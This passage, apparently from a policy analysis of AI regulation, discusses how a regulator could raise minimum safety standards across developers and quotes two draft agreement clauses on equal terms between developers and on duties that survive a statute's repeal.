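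The minimum should rise as safety methods improve, but not automatically. ARI would let the regulator raise the standard for everyone after one developer shows that a stronger measure works. This would spread good practice, but it could discourage developers from revealing what they can do. The regulator could reduce that problem by rewarding the first developer, for example with fewer routine audits.

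Two more clauses would fit an agreement into such a statute:

> **Clause 20.** The Agency shall not agree to weaker terms with another developer of comparable models unless it publishes its reasons 30 days in advance. The Developer may challenge those reasons before the panel in clause 5.

> **Clause 21.** If a statute sets a stricter duty than this agreement, the Developer shall meet the stricter duty. If that statute later lapses, the duties in this agreement shall remain contractually binding until the agreed end date.

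Clause 20 does not automatically entitle every developer to the best terms a competitor has obtained, since each concession would then spread to the whole industry. Clause 21 would keep the testing and reporting duties in force if a later Congress repealed the statute. The daily penalties in clause 14 would then be less secure, because a court would again ask whether they were a reasonable estimate of the agency's loss.
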